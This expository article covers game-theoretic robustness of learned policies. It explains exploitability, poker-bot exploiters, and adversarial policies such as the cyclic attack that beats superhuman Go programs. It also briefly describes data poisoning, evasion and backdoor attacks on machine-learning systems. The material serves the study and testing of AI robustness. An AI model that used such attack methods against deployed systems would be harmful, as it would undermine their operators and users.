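# Learned policies under strategic attack: exploitability, data manipulation and equilibrium-based training

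## Learned policies, attackers and the basic ideas of game theory

A learned policy is a rule for choosing actions that a computer derives from data or by trial and error. Spam filters, Go programs, robot controllers and chatbots all use learned policies. Many perform very well on average, which is how developers usually judge them, but average performance is a poor guide when someone has a reason to make the policy fail. For example, a spammer can reword a message until the filter lets it through.

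Researchers have developed several ways to make policies more robust to such attacks. Robust optimisation picks the policy with the best worst-case performance over a set of threats fixed in advance. Adversarial training trains a model on attacks found against its current version. Equilibrium-based training treats the learner and the attacker as players in a game and looks for a pair of strategies where neither player can do better by changing its own strategy alone. All of these methods use a few basic ideas from game theory.

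### How training produces a policy

A policy, usually written $\pi$, maps what a system observes to an action, or to probabilities over actions. For a spam filter, the observation is a message and the action is to deliver it or block it. For a language model, the observation is the text so far and the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word).

Supervised learning gets a policy from labelled examples. Developers collect pairs $(x_i, y_i)$, say messages and the correct verdict on each, and choose a loss function $\ell$ that puts a number on every mistake. An algorithm then adjusts the policy's parameters $\theta$ to make the average loss small:

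$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(\pi_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Reinforcement learning works without labels. The system acts, the environment returns a new observation and a reward, and the algorithm shifts the policy towards actions that brought more reward. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines the optimal policy as the one with the highest expected sum of rewards:

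$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Here $s_t$ is the state at step $t$, $a_t$ the action and $R$ the reward. The expectation is over all the randomness in the starting state, the policy's choices and the environment's responses. Developers typically train language models in both ways, first to imitate a large body of text and then by reinforcement learning, with a reward based on human preferences or on automatic checks, such as whether code passes its tests.

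Both formulas contain an average, which is useful when future cases come from the same source as the training cases. The training average is then a fair estimate of future performance, and nobody has to list in advance everything that might go wrong. However, the average weights each case by how often it occurs. If a filter always misjudges one odd type of message that makes up one in 10,000 training examples, the flaw adds only 0.01 percentage points to the error rate, so fixing it barely improves the training average. A spammer who finds the flaw will send only that type of message, and the filter's error rate on that spammer's mail will be 100%. Similarly, positions that a game-playing program's training opponents never reach contribute nothing to its average reward, however badly it would play them.

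The assumption that cases come from a fixed source fails when a learned policy faces an attacker. *Understanding Model Selection for Learning in Strategic Environments* (Handina and Mazumdar, 2024) separates stationary environments, where the other side has only one available action, from environments where it chooses actions to pursue its own goals. Much of the standard theory of learning concerns stationary environments.

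### Three points of attack

An adversary can attack a policy by manipulating the data it learns from, by manipulating the inputs it receives once in use, or by acting against it in a shared environment.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines poisoning as the corruption of training data. The attacker inserts or modifies training examples, and the resulting damage remains in the policy when it is used. The taxonomy traces the technique to attacks on worm detection in 2006 and on spam filtering in 2008. In "clean-label" poisoning, the planted examples do harm even though someone other than the attacker labels them.

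In an evasion attack, the attacker leaves the trained policy unchanged and alters what it observes, often too slightly for a person to notice. Altered images of this sort have made vision systems mistake stop signs for speed limit signs. A backdoor attack requires access both during and after training. The attacker plants a pattern in the training data and later adds the same pattern to an input to trigger the mistake.

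With an opponent in the same environment, nobody has to tamper with anything. The opponent makes legal moves, the policy observes them correctly, and it still loses. The reason shows up in how the environment looks from the learner's side. Take one learner and one opponent, and let $\mathcal{T}(s' \mid s, a, b)$ be the probability that the game moves from state $s$ to state $s'$ when the learner does $a$ and the opponent does $b$. If the opponent follows policy $\sigma$, the learner in effect faces

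$$\mathcal{T}_{\sigma}(s' \mid s, a) = \sum_b \sigma(b \mid s)\, \mathcal{T}(s' \mid s, a, b)$$

The rules $\mathcal{T}$ stay fixed, but the learner's environment changes when an opponent's strategy $\sigma$ changes. Murphy notes that a learner can treat other agents as noise in the environment and apply ordinary single-agent methods. The resulting policy fits the opponents it met in training, and an opponent with a different $\sigma$ can lead it into situations it did not encounter there.

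How much the attacker knows matters at all three points. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish white-box attackers, who know everything about the system, including its defences, from black-box attackers, who may only be able to send it queries. The white-box assumption is often unrealistic and is mainly useful for testing a system against the worst case. Game theorists make a similar assumption when they suppose that the opponent fully knows a player's strategy.

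### A game with two sites

A defender has one guard and two sites, A and B. An attacker picks one site to attack, without seeing where the guard is. An attack on a guarded site does no damage. If the site is unguarded, the defender loses 2 at site A or 1 at site B, and the attacker gains the same amount.

| Defender's loss | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Guard A | 0 | 1 |
| Guard B | 2 | 0 |

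The numbers in the table are payoffs, which measure how good or bad each outcome is for a player. Since one side's gain is the other's loss, the game is zero-sum. A pure strategy is a definite choice, such as "guard A". A mixed strategy is a random choice among pure strategies with set probabilities, such as "guard A two times in three". A best response is a strategy that does best against a fixed strategy of the other player.

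Suppose the defender learns from records in which attackers went to each site half the time. Guarding A then gives an average loss of $\tfrac12 \times 1 = \tfrac12$, and guarding B gives $\tfrac12 \times 2 = 1$. Always guarding A is the best response to those records, so a learner that minimises average loss will settle on it. An attacker who notices this will go to B every time, which doubles the loss from $\tfrac12$ to 1. Exploitability, the standard measure of this weakness, compares such a loss with the loss under optimal play. Retraining on the new attacks leads to a cycle. The defender switches to guarding B, the attacker switches to A, the defender returns to guarding A, and the attacker returns to B, so no pair of pure strategies is stable.

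Mixing stops the cycle. Let the defender guard A with probability $p$. An attack on A then does an expected damage of $2(1-p)$, and an attack on B does $p$. The attacker may mix too, but the calculation can ignore that. A mixture of two attacks does damage somewhere between the two, so, as von Stengel (2022), in *Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality*, shows for zero-sum games in general, a best response can never earn more than the best pure strategy does. The defender's worst case is therefore the larger of $2(1-p)$ and $p$. The first falls as $p$ rises and the second grows, so the worst case is smallest where they meet:

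$$2(1-p) = p \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = \tfrac{2}{3}, \quad \text{expected loss } \tfrac{2}{3}$$

Now let the attacker attack A with probability $q$. The defender loses $1-q$ by guarding A and $2q$ by guarding B, and will choose whichever is smaller. The attacker wants that smaller number to be as large as possible, which again happens where the two are equal:

$$1-q = 2q \quad\Rightarrow\quad q = \tfrac{1}{3}, \quad \text{expected loss } \tfrac{2}{3}$$

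So the defender guards A two times in three, the attacker attacks A one time in three, and the defender expects to lose 2/3 per attack. These strategies form a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of strategies, one for each player, where no player gains by changing only their own. If only one player changes strategy here, the expected loss is still 2/3, whichever site the attacker attacks or the defender guards.

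The attacker mostly goes for the less valuable site, B, because each player's probabilities make the other player indifferent between the two sites. The guard is usually at A because A matters more, so the attacker does no better there than at B. With general losses $a$ at site A and $b$ at site B, the same algebra shows that the guard is at A with probability $a/(a+b)$ and the attacker chooses A with probability $b/(a+b)$, which falls as $a$ increases. The expected loss is $ab/(a+b)$.

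The equilibrium strategy also has the drawback that the defender loses 2/3 on average against every attacker, even a foolish one. If an attacker always goes to A, a defender who knows this can avoid any loss by staying there, but the equilibrium defender still loses 2/3 on average. Whether a defender should aim for equilibrium play is therefore a separate question.

### The minimax theorem

It was no accident that the two calculations both came out at 2/3. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that they must agree in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many pure strategies. Write the table as a matrix $L$ of defender's losses, and let $x$ and $y$ be the defender's and the attacker's mixed strategies, so that the expected loss is $x^{\top} L y$. The minimax theorem is

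$$\min_x \max_y \; x^{\top} L y \;=\; \max_y \min_x \; x^{\top} L y \;=\; v$$

and $v$ is the value of the game. Roughgarden (2018), in *Barbados Lectures on Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics*, reads the two sides as two orders of play. On the left the defender commits to a mixed strategy first and the attacker replies. On the right the attacker goes first. Going second can only help in a zero-sum game, since the second player can adapt, and the surprise is that with mixed strategies it doesn't help at all. With pure strategies it does. A defender who must name a site in advance loses at least 1, and an attacker who must name one gains nothing. Randomising closes that gap, and both sides end up at 2/3.

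Roughgarden's proof uses linear programming, which optimises a linear quantity under linear constraints. In the two-site game, the defender looks for the smallest $v$ with $2(1-p) \le v$ and $p \le v$. The attacker looks for the largest $w$ with $1-q \ge w$ and $2q \ge w$. These two problems are duals of each other, and a central theorem of linear programming guarantees that dual problems of this kind have the same optimal value. Because algorithms can solve linear programs in polynomial time, they can also find equilibria of zero-sum games in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the matrix.

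A game with many moves can also be written as a single matrix, as Murphy explains, with a row for every deterministic policy, meaning every complete plan of what to do in every situation. For most games of interest, such as Go or poker, this matrix is far too large to be practical, so developers have to use learning and approximation.

The guarantee assumes, in von Stengel's statement of the rules, that the opponent may know the probabilities but not the choice actually drawn. Roughgarden mentions a robot hand at the University of Tokyo that wins at rock-paper-scissors every time, because a very fast camera detects what the human hand is about to do. No mixed strategy helps against such an opponent. In the two-site game, an attacker who could see the guard would always hit the empty site. The equilibrium defender would then lose $\tfrac23 \times 1 + \tfrac13 \times 2 = \tfrac43$ on average,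 and would do better to stay at A and lose 1. A classifier that always gives the same answer to the same input is in a similar position, because it plays a pure strategy and so has no random draw that could be hidden from the attacker.

### General-sum games and commitment

Real attackers and defenders seldom have exactly opposite interests. For instance, an attacker spends resources on an attack, and the defender does not gain them. Games without the zero-sum restriction are called general-sum. John Nash proved in 1950 that every such game with finitely many players and pure strategies has at least one equilibrium, possibly in mixed strategies. However, many of the properties that make equilibrium attractive in the two-site game do not hold in general-sum games.

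In a two-player zero-sum game, a player who uses any equilibrium strategy secures the value of the game, whatever the other does. A general-sum game can have several equilibria with different payoffs, and playing a strategy from one of them guarantees little. For example, two people may want to spend the evening together but disagree about whether to go to the opera or a football match. Both going to the opera is an equilibrium, and so is both going to the match. If each follows a different equilibrium, they spend the evening apart and both get the worst payoff. An equilibrium can also be bad for everybody. In the prisoner's dilemma, with the sentences Murphy uses, the only equilibrium has both prisoners betraying each other and serving three years, although they would have served one year each if both had stayed silent. Equilibria are also harder to compute in general games than in two-player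 zero-sum games. The general problem is PPAD-complete, and researchers expect no efficient algorithm for problems in that class.

Handina and Mazumdar also found that a learner can do worse with a larger class of possible policies, contrary to what machine learning developers generally expect. They built a game with a chain of 50 states in which the learner earns more as play moves further along the chain. The other player lets the game advance only if the learner is not too likely to take the action it always prefers in the short run. When they restricted the learner to policies closer to a coin flip, its equilibrium payoff broadly rose. The restriction helped because it limited how likely the learner was to take that action, a commitment the unrestricted learner could not have kept. In zero-sum games, having more options never lowers the learner's equilibrium payoff.

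The solution concept for games with commitment is the Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player, the leader, commits to a strategy first, knowing that the follower will observe it and best-respond. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) gives a small example of the value of commitment. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff.

| | c | d |
|---|---|---|
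| a | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| b | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If both move at once, the row player will play a, which gives 1 more than b whatever the column player does. The column player's best response is c, and the row player gets 1. Suppose instead that the row player commits to an even mix of a and b. The column player now expects ½ from either column. By the usual convention, an indifferent follower picks the column the leader prefers, here d, so the row player gets 2.5. The result barely depends on this convention, since committing to b slightly more than half the time makes d strictly better for the follower and lowers the leader's payoff only a little.

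Korzhyk and colleagues had in mind cases such as Los Angeles International Airport, which used a Stackelberg model to randomise police checkpoints and dog patrols, and the US Federal Air Marshals, who used one to assign marshals to flights. The defender is modelled as the leader because an attacker can watch the patrols for weeks before acting. A deployed policy with fixed parameters is in much the same position, since anyone with access can probe it for as long as they like. If the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, the leader never does worse than in a Nash equilibrium of the same game, because it can always commit to its Nash strategy. In a finite two-player zero-sum game it also does no better, so the two-site defender can publish the probability of 2/3 and the expected loss stays at 2/3.

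## Exploitability and how it is measured

A defender in the two-site game who departs from the equilibrium mix loses more than 2/3 per attack once an attacker notices, and exploitability measures how much more. It is the value of the game minus the policy's payoff against a best response:

$$\text{expl}(\pi) = v - \min_{\sigma} u(\pi, \sigma)$$

Here $u(\pi, \sigma)$ is the expected payoff of policy $\pi$ against an opponent's strategy $\sigma$, and $v$ is the value of the game for $\pi$'s side. No policy can guarantee more than $v$, so exploitability is never negative.

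Suppose the defender learns from records in which 90% of attacks went to site A. On those records, it would have lost an average of $0.1 \times 1 = 0.1$ per attack by guarding A and $0.9 \times 2 = 1.8$ by guarding B, so it learns to always guard A. The equilibrium defender would have done much worse on the same records, losing 2/3 per attack. But the learned policy loses 1 per attack to an attacker who always goes to B, so its exploitability is $1 - \tfrac23 = \tfrac13$.

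Subtracting the value matters because many games favour one side. An extreme case is 3×3 Dark Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite edges without seeing the other's pieces. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* that the first player wins every time with optimal play. The game's value for the second player is therefore a certain loss, and since no policy can do worse than that, every second-player policy has an exploitability of zero.

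### Pairs of policies and NashConv

Researchers often train a policy for each side and report one figure for the pair. Rudolph and colleagues use

$$\text{expl}(\pi_1, \pi_2) = \tfrac12 \Big[\, \max_{\rho} \, J(\rho, \pi_2) \;-\; \min_{\sigma} \, J(\pi_1, \sigma) \,\Big]$$

where $J$ is player 1's expected payoff. The first term is the most that anyone could earn against $\pi_2$, and the second is what $\pi_1$ earns against its worst opponent. Adding and subtracting $v$ splits the expression in brackets into $(\max J - v) + (v - \min J)$, which is the exploitability of $\pi_2$ plus that of $\pi_1$. So the formula gives the average of the two, and nobody needs to know $v$ to compute it. This is convenient, since in most large games nobody does.

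In the two-site game, if the defender always guards A and the attacker goes to A 90% of the time, then against a best response the defender loses 1 and the attacker gains only 0.1. The difference is 0.9, of which the defender's exploitability is 1/3 and the attacker's is 17/30. The average per player is 0.45.

Some researchers report NashConv without halving it. NashConv is the sum, over all players, of what each could gain by switching to a best response while the others stay as they are. *StratFormer* (2026), a paper on adapting to opponents in poker, notes that the software library OpenSpiel reports NashConv. The paper divides that figure by two to get a value per player. Two papers can therefore report figures that differ by a factor of two for the same policies, so comparing them requires checking which definition each one uses.

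If NashConv is zero, the policies form a Nash equilibrium. Each player's maximum gain from deviating is at least zero, because the player can always keep its current policy, so the gains sum to zero only if no player can gain by deviating. In a two-player zero-sum game, a policy with zero exploitability guarantees its player at least the value of the game against any opponent, and any two such policies, one for each side, form an equilibrium.

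If a policy's exploitability is $\varepsilon$, no opponent can push its average payoff more than $\varepsilon$ below the value of the game, even an opponent who knows all its probabilities. If $\varepsilon$ is instead an average over a pair of policies, each policy is only guaranteed to lose at most $2\varepsilon$ relative to the value, because one of them could account for the whole sum. A policy with low exploitability may still win little against weak opponents. Rudolph and colleagues say that in complex games, policies with low exploitability tend to win reliably in practice, but this is an observation about the games people have tried, and no theorem guarantees it.

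### Why win rates and ratings don't measure it

Average reward, win rate and Elo rating all depend on which opponents a policy has faced. An Elo rating, as used in chess, summarizes a player's results in one number, and the difference between two players' ratings predicts who will win. Rock-paper-scissors shows how much these measures can differ from exploitability. If a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, the value of the game is 0. A player who always chooses rock has an exploitability of 1, the worst possible, while a player who picks each option a third of the time has an exploitability of 0.

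In a five-player rock-paper-scissors tournament, one player always plays rock, one always plays paper, two always play scissors, and one mixes evenly among the three. Rock beats both scissors players, loses to paper and breaks even with the mixer, for a total of +1. Paper scores −1 and the others score 0. Rock wins because there are two scissors players, but it is as exploitable as a player can be. With only one scissors player, all four players would tie, even though three of them lose every round to the right opponent.

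Elo also can't represent a cycle in which rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper and paper beats rock, because it gives each player a single number. Rudolph and colleagues cite such cycles as a reason to distrust head-to-head results in large games with hidden information. They add that results are hard to compare across papers because research groups test against different opponents.

### Exact computation

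A fixed policy is in effect part of its opponent's environment, so finding a best response to it is a single-player problem. If both players see everything, a program can work backwards from the end of the game:

1. It gives every final position its payoff.
2. Where chance or the fixed policy acts, it averages the values of the positions that can follow, weighted by their probabilities.
3. Where the exploiter acts, it takes the action with the highest value.
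4. The value it reaches at the starting position is the best-response payoff.

Hidden information complicates the third step. The exploiter must choose the same action in all situations it cannot tell apart, which together make up an information state. The program therefore weights each situation in an information state by how likely the fixed policy and chance are to produce it, then picks the action that does best on average. In the two-site game, an attacker who doesn't see the guard has a single information state. A program that let the attacker choose separately for "guard at A" and "guard at B" would compute a loss of 4/3 for the equilibrium defender instead of 2/3, making the policy wrongly appear exploitable.

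Exploitability is hard to compute exactly in large games. Timbers, Bard and colleagues (2022) note in *Approximate Exploitability* that exact computation was feasible for two-player limit Texas hold'em, which has about $10^{14}$ decision points. No-limit hold'em, where players choose their own bet sizes, has about $10^{160}$, and Go has about $10^{170}$. Many researchers have therefore measured exploitability only in toy games such as Leduc hold'em, a poker game with six cards and 936 information states. Rudolph and colleagues object that success in toy games takes near-perfect play in a few recurring situations, while a policy for a large game must handle situations it never saw in training. To compare training algorithms, they wrote exact solvers for five bigger games, the largest with 29 billion states and 27 million information states. The solvers take roughly 30 to 90 seconds per policy,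 partly because they generate payoffs as needed instead of storing them all.

### Local best response in poker

When a game is too large for exact methods, any legal opponent gives a lower bound on a policy's exploitability. If some strategy wins 2 per game from the policy, a best response wins at least 2. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, used this bound in a method they call local best response.

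The method needs access to the policy's action probabilities. At the start of a hand it treats all private hands the opponent could hold as equally likely. Whenever the opponent acts, it multiplies the probability of each possible hand by the probability that the policy would have acted that way with it, and rescales the results to sum to one. It then compares its own options on the assumption that nobody bets again after its next action. If the pot is $P$, calling costs $c$ and its chance of winning is $w$, calling is worth

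$$U(\text{call}) = wP - (1-w)c$$

For a raise of $a$, it also computes the probability $f$ that the opponent folds, and its chance $w'$ of beating the hands that don't:

$$U(\text{raise } a) = fP + (1-f)\big[w'(P+a) - (1-w')(c+a)\big]$$

Folding is worth 0. If the pot is 10, there is nothing to call and the chance of winning is 60%, checking is worth 6. If a bet of 10 makes the opponent fold half the time, and the chance of winning against the remaining hands is 45%, betting is worth $5 + 0.5\,(9 - 5.5) = 6.75$, so the method bets.

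Lisý and Bowling tested four bots from the Annual Computer Poker Competition, including Slumbot and Act1, which placed second and third in 2016. All four came from solving a simplified game that groups similar hands together and allows only a few bet sizes. Fewer than 24 thousandths of a big blind (a forced opening bet) per hand separated the top three of 2016 in their matches, but local best response won more than 3,180 thousandths per hand from every bot tested. Against a worst-case opponent, each of these bots would have lost less than a quarter as much by folding every hand, which loses 750 thousandths per hand. Slumbot beat Act1 in the competition, but local best response won more from Slumbot.

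The amounts depended heavily on how the researchers set up the method. They also tested a bot that tracked all cards exactly but had learned only four actions: fold, call, bet the size of the pot and go all in. These are the winnings of local best response in thousandths of a big blind per hand:

| When it may bet, and how much | Slumbot | Act1 | Exact-card bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four rounds, 56 bet sizes | 763 | 2,429 | 1,607 |
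| Last two rounds, 56 bet sizes | 3,763 | 3,302 | 2,403 |
| Last two rounds, pot-size or all-in | 4,020 | 2,597 | −536 |

Local best response can win more when it has to wait before betting, because it is greedy. Against an opponent who always calls, a best response waits until all the cards are dealt, then goes all in whenever it is more likely to win than lose. It bets on half the hands and wins three quarters of those bets, for a net gain of a quarter of a stack, or 50 big blinds, per hand. Local best response goes all in as soon as its chance of winning passes 50%, and later cards sometimes lower that chance. It won 34 big blinds per hand when it could bet from the start and 49 when it had to wait until the third round.

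The exact-card bot shows that a policy can be exploitable even when an exploiter loses to it. Limited to the bot's own four actions, local best response lost 536, although an exact best response limited to the same actions wins 90. When local best response could use bet sizes unfamiliar to the bot, it won 2,403, because the bot did a poor job of mapping those bets onto the nearest ones it knew.

The same ambiguity came up with DeepStack, a much stronger no-limit poker program. *DeepStack* (2017) reports that local best response lost more than 350 thousandths of a big blind per game to the program under a variety of settings. The paper allows that DeepStack may be much harder to exploit than earlier bots, or that finding its weaknesses may take a deeper search. The loss gives no useful lower bound on exploitability, which can't be below zero.

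### Learned best responses

Local best response assumes that nobody bets again, which is a rule of thumb about poker. Timbers and colleagues replaced this rule with a neural network, which lets the method work in other games. Their algorithm, ISMCTS-BR, combines reinforcement learning with a tree search. At each decision, it randomly draws a full situation, including the opponent's hidden cards, based on how likely each is given the opponent's policy and past actions. It plays forward from there, exploring moves of its own that look promising or that it has rarely tried, and using the fixed policy for the opponent's moves. When it reaches a new position, the network estimates the outcome. After many simulations, it makes a move, favouring those it explored most. The results of finished games train the network further.

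The first tests of ISMCTS-BR used cases where the exact NashConv was known. In limit hold'em, a player who acts at random has a NashConv of 8,800 thousandths of a big blind. Local best response found 5,690 of this, and ISMCTS-BR found 7,960. (The table gives 1,500 for always folding, twice the 750 above, because NashConv adds up both seats.) Against rough approximations of equilibrium play in seven small games, ISMCTS-BR found between 94.9% and 99.9% of the exact NashConv.

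In no-limit hold'em, the more general algorithm won 1,259 thousandths of a big blind per hand from a reconstruction of Slumbot. That is more than the poker-specific local best response won without the waiting rule, but less than a third of the 4,020 it won with the rule. The general algorithm therefore missed most of a weakness that researchers already knew about.

Timbers and colleagues also trained exploiters against two versions of AlphaZero, a program that learns Go by self-play. The standard version won only 23.25% of its games against a modified one, but the exploiter beat the standard version in about 20% of games and the modified one in about 40%, so by this measure the standard version looked more robust. When they trained the exploiter in stages, gradually raising AlphaZero's search from one simulation per move to the full 800, its success rate rose to around 90%. Other researchers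 later attacked superhuman Go programs by the same general method of training an exploiter against a frozen program.

The jump to 90% casts doubt on the earlier ranking. The figures of 20% and 40% were far below what a better-trained exploiter could achieve, so they may reflect how quickly one exploiter learned rather than how exploitable the two versions were. Learning speed still matters when an attacker has limited time. In Leduc hold'em, the same paper compares a player who always folds with a partly trained equilibrium policy. Their exact exploitability is almost the same, at 1 and 1.01, but the exploiter took longer to learn how to beat the partly trained policy.

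Many recent papers use a simpler method, training an exploiter with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *NashPG*, computed exact exploitability in games of up to about 27 million information states and trained exploiters in three games with more than $10^{20}$ information states. They gave every exploiter the same training budget for fairness, but the bounds can still differ in tightness because one policy can be harder to learn against than another. They therefore added head-to-head matches, which broadly agreed with the ranking of policies based on the exploiters' results.

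Simple checks can reveal a poor search for exploiters. *NashDreamer* (2026) describes training ten exploiters from different random starting points and reporting the best result, since one successful attack is enough to show that a policy is exploitable. It also flags any exploiter that earns less than the evaluated policies earn against each other. An exploiter could always match that score by copying the policy that normally plays its side, so a lower score proves that the search fell short, though a higher score does not prove that the search found the strongest attack.

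### The exploiters trained against Solly

*Outbidding and Outbluffing Elite Humans* (Dewey, Botyánszki et al., 2025) presents Solly, a program that learned a reduced form of Liar's Poker by self-play. Each player holds hidden digits, and players take turns bidding on how often a digit appears across all hands, until all the other players challenge a bid. According to the paper, world-class human players cannot easily exploit Solly.

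Exploiters trained against Solly found weaknesses in its play. In the two-player game, Solly won only 44% of 1,000 hands against its exploiter and lost about 0.12 units per hand. In the three-player game, one exploiter played against two frozen copies of Solly. A player who won every round with a successful bid would earn 2 units per round. The exploiter earned about 1 unit per round against a barely trained version of Solly and about 0.25 against later versions.

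The fall from 1 to 0.25 is probably due in part to lower exploitability, but the same curve would appear if Solly's weaknesses had only become harder for this exploiter to find. The exploiter was a small network with three layers of 64 units, and it trained on 32 million games, while Solly trained on between 0.5 and 2.5 billion hands. Dewey and colleagues call the result a lower bound and say that a better exploiter might find more.

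The human games are even weaker evidence. Solly played five experts for 20 hands each in the two-player version that the exploiter also played, and lost 0.04 units per hand, with a standard error of 0.10. Twenty hands give a person very little chance to find and exploit a weakness, so the result is closer to a win rate against strong players new to Solly than to a measure of exploitability.

### Three or more players

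The sum of possible gains still makes sense with more players. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) divides it by the number of players $n$:

$$e(\pi) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big[\max_{\pi_i'} u_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) - u_i(\pi)\Big]$$

Here $\pi_{-i}$ stands for the policies of everyone except player $i$. The measure is still zero exactly when the policies form a Nash equilibrium, but the guarantee for each player no longer holds, because the formula lets only one player deviate at a time.

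Suppose three players each choose heads or tails, and a player who is alone in their choice pays 1 to each of the others. If all three choose with equal probability, each expects 0 and nobody can gain by deviating, so this is an equilibrium with zero exploitability. If two of them instead always choose heads, the third, still choosing at random, is alone half the time and loses 1 per round on average. The third player could avoid this loss by also switching to heads, but no strategy avoids it if the other two secretly agree on a random choice before each round. The game also has several equilibria, and a player who chooses heads when the others have settled on tails loses 2 every round. So there is no single value to measure a policy against, and a policy that is part of one equilibrium may do badly when the other players do not follow the same equilibrium.

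Something like this may have happened to Solly when Dewey and colleagues seated it with two copies of o3, a language model from OpenAI. One copy gained 15 units per 100 rounds, the other lost 12 and Solly lost 3. The researchers suspect that the copies colluded by accident. Both bid by the same predictable rule, so each bid revealed a good deal about the bidder's hand, and the copy that played just before Solly seemed to benefit. The test was preliminary and used a limited number of hands, and a loss of 3 could easily be chance. But the exploiter's 0.25 units per round came from a single learner facing two copies of Solly, so it does not limit how much two opponents could win from Solly by coordinating.

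## How weak opponents beat superhuman Go programs

An adversarial policy is trained to make a particular opponent perform badly, and it doesn't have to be good at the game. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) trained such policies against simulated humanoids that had learned a two-player contest by self-play. The humanoids were less capable than people, which might have been the only reason they were easy to beat. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) tested this explanation on KataGo, the strongest Go program then publicly available.

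Go players take turns placing stones on a 19×19 grid, and each tries to control more of the board. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. The game ends when both players pass. KataGo learned by self-play. Its neural network proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a tree search looks ahead from the current position. Researchers measure search in visits per move. Wang and colleagues estimated that KataGo plays like a weak professional without search and better than any human when it uses more than about 128 visits.

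### Training against a frozen KataGo

The attacker had what Wang and colleagues call gray-box access, meaning it could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read the network's parameters. It started from random parameters, played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to beat KataGo, not imitate it.

Like the exploiters that Timbers and colleagues trained against AlphaZero, the attacker used a tree search that took the opponent's moves from the opponent's own network. This only approximates KataGo's play, because KataGo normally searches before it moves. Simulating that search too would have been exact, but it would have multiplied the computation by KataGo's number of visits, so Wang and colleagues mostly used the approximation.

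An untrained network would almost always lose to full-strength KataGo, so this attacker also trained in stages. It first played early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to a stronger one whenever it won often enough. Once it could beat the latest network playing without search, the researchers kept doubling KataGo's search, up to 131,072 visits.

The first attack they found looks like a scoring technicality. The attacker secured one corner and left a few stones scattered across the area that KataGo controlled. KataGo then passed, and the attacker ended the game by passing too. Under the computer rules KataGo had trained with, it got no points for territory that still had enemy stones in it, so it lost. After its final move, KataGo's network had estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%. The attacker was trained with only 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9%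 of games when KataGo played without search, but it stopped working once KataGo used 32 visits of search. When the researchers barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, the attacker lost every game.

They then repeated the training against the patched program and got a much more serious attack, the cyclic attack:

1. The attacker places a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it, so that KataGo's stones form a ring.
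2. The attacker surrounds the ring from outside.
3. It fills the remaining empty points next to the ring and captures the whole thing.

KataGo could usually save its ring by capturing the small group inside it, which an amateur would see. But for most of the game its network typically put its chance of winning above 99%, and the estimate often dropped sharply only one move before it lost the ring.

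The cyclic attacker won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo playing without search. Against the ordinary program, it won 97.3% of 1,000 games at 4,096 visits and 72% of 50 games at 10 million visits, which takes over an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware. Training the attacker took 2,223 GPU-days (days of work by one V100 graphics processor), about 14% of what Wang and colleagues estimated for KataGo.

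These results give a lower bound on KataGo's exploitability, which is how far its win rate against a best response falls below an optimal player's. An optimal player wins at least half its games if the players take each colour equally often and draws are impossible. KataGo won 2.7% of its games at 4,096 visits, so its exploitability at that setting is at least 0.473 in win probability, out of a maximum of 0.5.

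### Losing to novices, beating other programs

The same attacker is bad at Go. Tony Wang, a novice, beat it by 36.5 and 65.5 points, according to *Human games*, the project's page of game records. He beat the passing attacker by more than 250 points. The researchers also let the public play the cyclic attacker on the Go server KGS for a month. After more than 2,300 games, it ranked around 17 kyu, a novice's level. It was at some disadvantage because its search still modeled its opponent as KataGo. But Wang and colleagues doubted that an accurate model of its human opponents would have helped much, because the attacker transferred poorly even between versions of KataGo.

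So the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat novices, and a novice beats the attacker. A single Elo rating cannot represent this rock-paper-scissors cycle. Some theorists had argued that such cycles become rare in games like Go as players get stronger, and that self-play should therefore have little trouble with them at KataGo's level.

Two other superhuman Go programs share KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the cyclic attacker won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo. These win rates are low, but the best human players almost never beat either program.

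People were better than the attacker at applying the attack to other programs. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the attacker's games and then used the cyclic attack by hand. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot then available on KGS. In the game he lost, the capture still worked, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win. He also won after giving the bot nine handicap stones, a head start that would let a top human beat practically anyone. This rules out the explanation that the attacker had only found a freak sequence of moves that works against only one network.

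More search helps KataGo, up to a point. Pelrine identified the last winnable position in each of ten games that KataGo had lost at 1,600 visits. With 500,000 visits, KataGo ranked a winning move first in eight of them. However, the attacker trained against deeper search set traps further ahead. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost at a million visits, it still chose a losing move with a billion.

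### Measuring robustness by what an attack costs

Almost any Go program is exploitable to some degree, because nobody can compute perfect play on a full-sized board. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses three more practical definitions of robustness.

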